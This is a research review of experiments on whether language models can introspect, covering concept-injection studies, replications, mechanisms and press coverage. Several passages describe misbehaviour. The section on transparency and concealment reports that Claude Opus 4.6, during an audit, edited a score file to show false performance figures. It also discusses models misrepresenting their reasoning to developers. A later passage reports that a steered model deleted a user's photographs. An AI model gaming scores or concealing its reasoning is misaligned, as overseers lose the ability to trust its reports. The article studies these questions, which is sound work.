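In the remaining experiment, which used no injection, Lindsey told the model to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second condition, he told it not to think about the word. He then measured how closely the model's activations while it wrote the sentence matched the word's concept vector.

The match was stronger under "think" than under "don't think" in every model, and in most models the match stayed above the level for unrelated words even under "don't think". Offering a reward for thinking about the word, or threatening a punishment, had nearly the same effect as a direct instruction. Mentioning the word, as in "I often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference or none. In the Claude 3 models, the word was still active in the final layer, as it would be if they were about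 to output it. In Opus 4.1, it had faded by the final layer and had practically no effect on the output.

The model could do all of this without knowing anything about itself. It never reports on its state, and all four criteria concern such reports. The word "aquariums" is in the prompt, so attention, the part of each layer that fetches information from other tokens, will carry some trace of it forward even without an instruction to think about it. The instruction may mark the word as worth more attention, through the same mechanism that lets a model write about a topic on request. Lindsey concedes that the task may not involve introspective awareness and includes it to give a fuller picture.

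Anthropic later ran a version of the experiment whose result is harder to explain as a leftover from the prompt. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of activation patterns, called the J-space, each tied to a word the model could say later. The researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The pattern for "nine" appeared, followed in later layers by the one for "seven", although neither number was in the prompt. Claude was therefore doing the calculation silently on request, though this too shows control of an internal state rather than knowledge of it.

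### Different layers, different mechanisms

Lindsey looked for the simplest mechanism that could produce each result. The table lists these guesses alongside the layer where injection worked best in Opus 4.1.

| Task | Most effective layer | Simplest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Report an injected thought | About two-thirds through | A detector for activity that doesn't fit the context |
| Separate a thought from text | The same layer | Different attention components fetch the text and the concept |
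| Disown or accept a prefilled word | Slightly over halfway | A comparison of the word with the model's earlier prediction |

Injecting at the two-thirds layer had no effect in the prefill test, even though its prompt began the same way as the prompt in the test of separating thoughts from text. This would be unexpected if the model used a single internal monitor to answer every kind of question about its state. Lindsey thinks it more likely that the model uses several narrow circuits, each developed for some other purpose.

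The other two tasks work best at the same layer, which is weaker evidence that they share a mechanism. Lindsey computed each vector at the layer where he injected it, so the best layer depends partly on where the model represents concepts clearly, regardless of how it then uses them.

The proposed detector is also an incomplete explanation. Models don't encounter injected vectors in training, so the detector must have developed for some other purpose, which is unknown. It would also have to be selective, since Opus 4.1 detects some concepts more easily than others. Even so, Lindsey told VentureBeat that he could think of "some boring linear algebra mechanism" that would produce each result.

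### What Anthropic claimed and what the press reported

Lindsey concludes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that current models have "some functional awareness of their own internal states". The word "functional" limits the claim to what a model can do and leaves out what, if anything, it feels. Lindsey also calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". He notes that the experiments used only a few prompts, and that the Claude models differ in too many ways to tell why some do better.

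The experiments verify only that the model detected an injection and named the concept. Opus 4.1 may have been embellishing when it called the all-capitals vector "overly intense" or claimed an emotional reaction to other vectors.

Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from the results. Some philosophers distinguish access consciousness, meaning information available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experience. Lindsey says the results are arguably evidence of access consciousness but do not bear directly on phenomenal consciousness. Theories of consciousness also disagree about how much introspection matters. Higher-order theories hold that consciousness requires representations of one's own mental states, which the study couldn't test for directly. Theories that require a biological brain might treat the results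 as irrelevant.

Anthropic similarly said that the J-space findings don't settle whether Claude is conscious or feels anything, but its wording was bolder. In *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), Axios counted more than 200 uses of "conscious" in the research paper.

Some coverage of the 2025 study was careful. Ars Technica put the main weakness in its headline, *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*, and The Decoder's *According to Anthropic, language models can perceive some of their own internal states* called the hit rate modest. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) said that Claude wasn't "waking up", but also that models answer questions about their internal states with "surprising accuracy", which is generous given that the best models failed the study's test four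 times in five.

In *Anthropic Experiment Reveals AI's Nascent Self-Reflection*, ForkLog got the paper's title wrong, replacing "Awareness" with "Consciousness", though it reported in the same article that the study isn't about consciousness. ForkLog also publishes in Russian, so this may be a translation error.

Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, but among the other models performance wasn't closely related to capability. Lindsey's statement to Transformer that "there's not a clear trend line" therefore fits the data better than VentureBeat's report of a "clear trend" towards better introspection in more capable models. Lindsey contributed to some of the confusion, because his discussion of safety refers to a "trend toward greater introspective capacity in more capable models".

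Transformer ran a subtitle that quoted Claude reporting an intrusive thought about "betrayal". It changed the subtitle after a reader complained that this sounded sinister only because of the concept the researchers had chosen to inject. The complaint was fair, since the quotation reflects what Lindsey put into the model and is not evidence of Claude's intentions.

A year later, Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reported more cautiously that models could "at least sometimes" detect injections and that this "looked a lot like introspection". By then other researchers had tested the claim many times. Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) calls their results "fairly messy".

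### More transparent models, or better concealment

If models could report reliably on their internal states, developers could ask a model why it made a decision, how sure it was or where its reasoning was weak, and have some reason to believe the answer. Lindsey also sees a danger in models that lack this ability. He told Transformer that it is bad if one part of a model does something dangerous and "the other part doesn't know that's happening".

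A model that recognised that its goals differed from its developers' could use the same ability to deceive them, by reporting selectively or misrepresenting what it was doing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that introspection could be "super useful" but could also make models "better at being unsafe". Lindsey expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, but he told VentureBeat that, for now, "you should not trust models when they tell you about their reasoning".

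In the aquarium experiment, Opus 4.1 kept a concept active without it showing in the text, which is a small part of what concealment would require. But Lindsey could still measure the concept in the activations, so it was hidden only from someone reading the output. He suggests that interpretability researchers may increasingly need to build "lie detectors" that compare a model's reports with its activations.

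Anthropic's J-space work is an early attempt at something similar. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the score file. As it wrote the false figures, the pattern for "manipulation" became active.

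## Do the results show introspection? Replications and objections

The main result on Claude depends on the model answering "yes" when a concept has been injected and "no" when nothing has. Other researchers have repeated the experiment on open models, whose activations anyone can read and change, and they disagree about how to interpret a "yes".

### A push towards "yes"

The most mundane explanation is that injecting a vector makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The share of "yes" answers didn't rise. Very strong injections made the replies incoherent, but the strength used in the main experiment did not.

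In a much smaller model, apparent detection of injected thoughts seems to come from a general bias towards answering "yes". In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how highly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored "YES" and "NO" as its next word. Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96 points. A strong injection in the first layer moved the gap towards "YES" by 3.19 points for a question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 points for factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical (a correlation of 0.999).

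The model had looked 97.3% accurate at that setting because the researchers counted any shift away from its usual preference as a detection. But the shift of 3.19 was smaller than the lead of 3.96, so on average the model still favoured "NO". The experiment shows the risk of measuring shifts, but it is a weaker argument against Lindsey, who counted actual answers. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, report the same result for the same model, so this is not independent confirmation. They also acknowledge that Lindsey's control found no such bias in the larger Claude models.

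Large open models also show little general bias toward answering "yes" during injections. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, put 20 plain questions to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B during injections. Of the questions it normally answered "no", each model answered "yes" much more often to only one. For Qwen, that question was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which it answered "yes" 22.7% of the time.

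If a vector simply pushes a model towards "yes", its opposite should push towards "no". Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, tested this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They paired concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected well and subtracted one from the other in both orders. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection for both resulting vectors, which a push along a single direction can't explain.

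A question that doesn't ask for a yes-or-no answer avoids the problem. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, though only for injections in the first few layers. So the small model has usable information about the injection that its yes-or-no answers don't show. However, it had to pick a sentence, and the injection might make the model attend more to the affected sentence, which would make that sentence's number the most likely answer.

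Training can improve this skill. In the fine-tuning study, Hahami and colleagues raised the average accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama from 9.6% to 60.6%. They also report that the skill carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger, but the evidence for this is weaker because the average score rose from 30.2% to only 52.2%, and guessing gives 50%.

### The right answer by the wrong route

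An injection might cause a correct report without acting through the state reported. For example, a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to say "bread", so the model may name the concept without recognising anything. Morris and Plunkett named this problem causal bypassing, and Hahami and colleagues cite it as their reason for leaving concept naming out of their tests.

Morris and Plunkett initially thought detection was safe from this problem. A vector for text in capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of injection, so they found it hard to see how it could produce the claim "I detect an injected thought" except through the altered state.

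One critic answered that a model steered toward mentioning bread might claim an injected thought because the claim gives it a way to mention bread. The critic compared this to a playwright who stands to win $1,000 by working the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, a scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright has the patient say "yes" and describe an aardvark. The playwright sees no aardvark and doesn't care what the patient feels, but "yes" is the easiest way to get the word in.

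Lindsey tested this by rewording the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected no injected thought. It could then mention bread as easily after answering "no" as after answering "yes". Opus 4.1 still succeeded on nine of 50 trials (18%), compared with about ten before the change. Macar and colleagues went further with a prompt that promised a reward for detecting an injection but a penalty for mentioning any concept. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives.

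The playwright explanation now looks unlikely, but the vector could still cause the model to say "yes" in other ways. Ruling them all out would require an intervention that changes one state and leaves everything else alone, and steering is much too imprecise to do that.

### Noticing without knowing what

Lindsey's success criterion combines noticing an injection with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald measured them separately, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but its rate of correct naming did not exceed 13.9% at any layer. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials, too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of several per cent.

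Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen's other wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the concepts that Lederman and Mahowald had injected. The models seem to detect that something is off and then say a common noun. If they could partly read an injected concept, their wrong guesses should resemble it.

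Three further experiments support this:

- The researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the injected word, which should make the word easier to guess. At one layer, this raised Qwen's correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection rose less than naming at every layer.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, detection hardly changed. Mentions of the right concept fell sharply for injections in later layers.
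- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Right ones took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, as if the continuing injection needed time to overcome "apple".

The most worrying results come from control questions in which Lederman and Mahowald kept the wording about trials and controls but changed what the model had to detect. At a layer where Qwen did well on the real question, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent replies. It also agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen still answered "yes" more often to the real question, so a bias toward "yes" does not explain all of those answers. But the plain factual questions had shown almost no bias in the same model, so Lindsey's control on Claude could have missed a bias tied to the framing of the experiment.

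They also asked Qwen whether someone had injected a thought into another model. At many layers, it answered "yes" as often as it did about itself. At other layers it answered "yes" less often, and in an earlier version of their paper they took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about Qwen itself produced a similar drop.

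A separate attempt on Llama 3.1 405B found no successes at all in 400 injected trials. This seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald, but the scoring differed:

| Experiment | What counts as a success | Counted among | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Opus 4.1 | Claims detection, then names the concept or a close relative | All trials | About 20% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, detection | Claims detection | Coherent replies | 53.9% (Qwen), 31.7% (Llama) |
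| Lederman and Mahowald, naming | Claims detection and names something loosely related | Coherent replies | 13.9% (Qwen), 12.9% (Llama) |
| Separate attempt, Llama | Much the same as Lindsey | All trials | 0% |

Lederman and Mahowald's grader would accept "cold" for "snow". Leaving out incoherent replies also raises their rates, because strong injections produce a lot of gibberish. The depth of the injection may matter even more. The failed attempt used layers 70 to 100, about where Lindsey's best layer would fall in a 126-layer network. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama's detection rate peaked at layer 30 and was only 4.3% at layer 70. The failed attempt also covered only two concepts and ran a compressed copy of the model, so it is weak evidence about whether Llama can detect injections at other layers.

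### Injections earlier in the conversation

In the experiments above, the vector was usually still active while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into an earlier turn of a conversation with fixed text, then removed it before asking the model about the injection. Any sign of the injection had to come from the model's stored activations for the earlier text.

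Their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, almost always denied an injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. After the model read a document explaining how it might access its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The researchers also read off an answer at each layer, and found a strong "yes" signal near layer 60 of 64 that faded in the last few layers. A model can therefore hold evidence of an injection that doesn't show in its answers.

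The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, so it doesn't simply bring out an ability that all models share. Another problem is that injection shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, it shifted these answers more than it shifted answers to the introspection question.

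Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could also recover some of the injected concepts. When the Qwen model had to choose from a list of nine, its late layers favoured "programming" 99.9% of the time after that concept was injected, but never favoured "cats" or "bread" after those were. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a concept's effects can persist without the model recognising them. Their objection is fair, because a leftover tendency to say "programming" would also make it the most likely choice from a list.

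### Is it only an alarm for odd situations?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask what the model notices, assuming it does notice something. In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injection were unusual, so a model that noticed only that its state was odd would score as well as one that noticed the tampering.

The researchers added a "gaslight" condition that should make the model's state unusual without tampering with its activations. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on ordinary trials, but they often labelled the gaslight trials as injections too.

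That result alone isn't very damaging, because the models could answer only "injection" or "nothing", and a model told that it is obsessed with bread has, in a loose sense, had a thought planted in it. The next version is harder to dismiss because it offered "manipulation through the text" as a third answer. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but, like the other two, failed with three.

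Singh and colleagues want evidence of a second-order process, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. Accurate detection isn't enough to show this, because a simple program could correctly print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large, without any second-order process. They accept that passing their three-way test wouldn't prove introspection. Failing it doesn't disprove introspection, since a system might know what it is thinking without knowing where the thought came from. They couldn't test Claude because its activations are available only inside Anthropic.

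Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that anomaly detection and introspection aren't mutually exclusive. In their view, noticing an internal anomaly can meet Lindsey's criteria, as long as the model doesn't simply translate the disturbance into words.

In their task, a model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model answers with a label or "none", and the researchers score only its first token, so it can't learn from its own reply. Average accuracy on injected trials was 44% for Llama 3.1 8B, 54% for Qwen3-4B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10% for choosing a position at random. When the researchers replaced a word in the text instead of injecting a concept, accuracy was at most about 11%. Injecting random vectors of the same size produced no more reports than injecting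 nothing, which counts against the idea of an alarm that responds to any disturbance.

The numbers make the models look somewhat better than they are. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. They injected concepts into Llama and Gemma at the first layer, where a disturbance is closer to a corrupted input than to an altered thought. When its digit labels were shuffled, Llama also reported an injection on 26 of 30 prompts that had none.

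Zou and colleagues found more useful evidence inside the models. They identified 32 "gate" heads, which influence whether a model reports any position, and one or two "router" heads, which help choose the position (heads are small units that make up a layer's attention). When they copied gate activity from an injection at one position and router activity from an injection at another, the model reported the router's position about 38% to 40% of the time and the gate's position at most 5% of the time. Returning the gates to normal suppressed reports even when the routers still supplied a position.

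The disturbance therefore doesn't translate directly into a label, which answers part of the objection. This doesn't settle whether the gates represent the model's own state. A burglar alarm with an off switch also separates detecting a problem from identifying which window is affected, and few people would call it introspective. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as introspection.

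### From a default "no" to a "yes"

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Some features (patterns of activity that respond to particular things) promote a "no" answer by default, and these are called gates. Other features, called evidence carriers, sit in the layers soon after the injection and respond to disturbances. When an injection activates the evidence carriers, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

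Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Information about which concept was injected can therefore be lost before the model answers "yes", which fits the wrong guesses of "apple". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The researchers found these features using a separately trained approximation of parts of the network. Zou and colleagues object that this approximation may not exactly match the model's own computation.

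The circuit is missing from models that have only had pretraining. The base version of Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues tested saved training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B to find out when the ability appears. The model raised many false alarms after pretraining and after training on example answers. It first distinguished trials with an injection from those without one after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

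They then repeated that stage with changes to see what mattered:

| Further training of OLMo | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs | +14.4 points |
| Preference pairs, shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Preferred answers only | −13.5 points |
| Preference pairs, reversed | −21.8 points |

The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter more than the subject, since training on any single subject area gave at least a small improvement. This narrows down why Lindsey found that Claude models with only pretraining failed the test. The ability is still weak in OLMo, which both detected and named the concept on only 7% of trials after the standard version of this training. Refusal training seems to hide some of the ability.

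### Reporting pain, and reporting language

Developers would mostly want reports about states more important than a concept like "bread". *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) used a vector that earlier researchers had derived by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added the vector to three open models while they answered neutral questions, then asked the models whether anything had changed. As a control, he also showed each model its altered answer with the vector removed, to measure how much it could infer from the text alone.

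Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. Even when the vector stayed active during the question, at about the strength the original researchers used, pain was named in at most 1.9% of trials. Yet a simple classifier could distinguish pain from sadness in the models' activations with 98% to 100% accuracy. Steering also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, Qwen deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain vector and 16% to 29% under the sadness vector.

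"Pain" may be the wrong name for this direction, since steered models wrote about guilt and worthlessness and never about physical pain, so a model that didn't report "pain" might have been right. But in the main runs, Qwen2.5-32B without extra training also reported every time that nothing had changed. With small add-ons trained for the purpose, the two smaller models reported the state perfectly on new tasks, so the information was available but the models didn't use it without the add-ons.

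Anthropic's 2026 work on the J-space starts instead with states that a model can already report. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) explain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that these states account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but still continued the passage in Spanish.

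The swap shows that Claude's report depends on a particular internal state, which is good evidence of grounding. But that state may cover very little, because whatever kept Claude writing in Spanish was unaffected. Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, see clear signs that information in the J-space is available for many uses, but only "preliminary signatures of self-monitoring". They also point to earlier Anthropic research on arithmetic, in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used.
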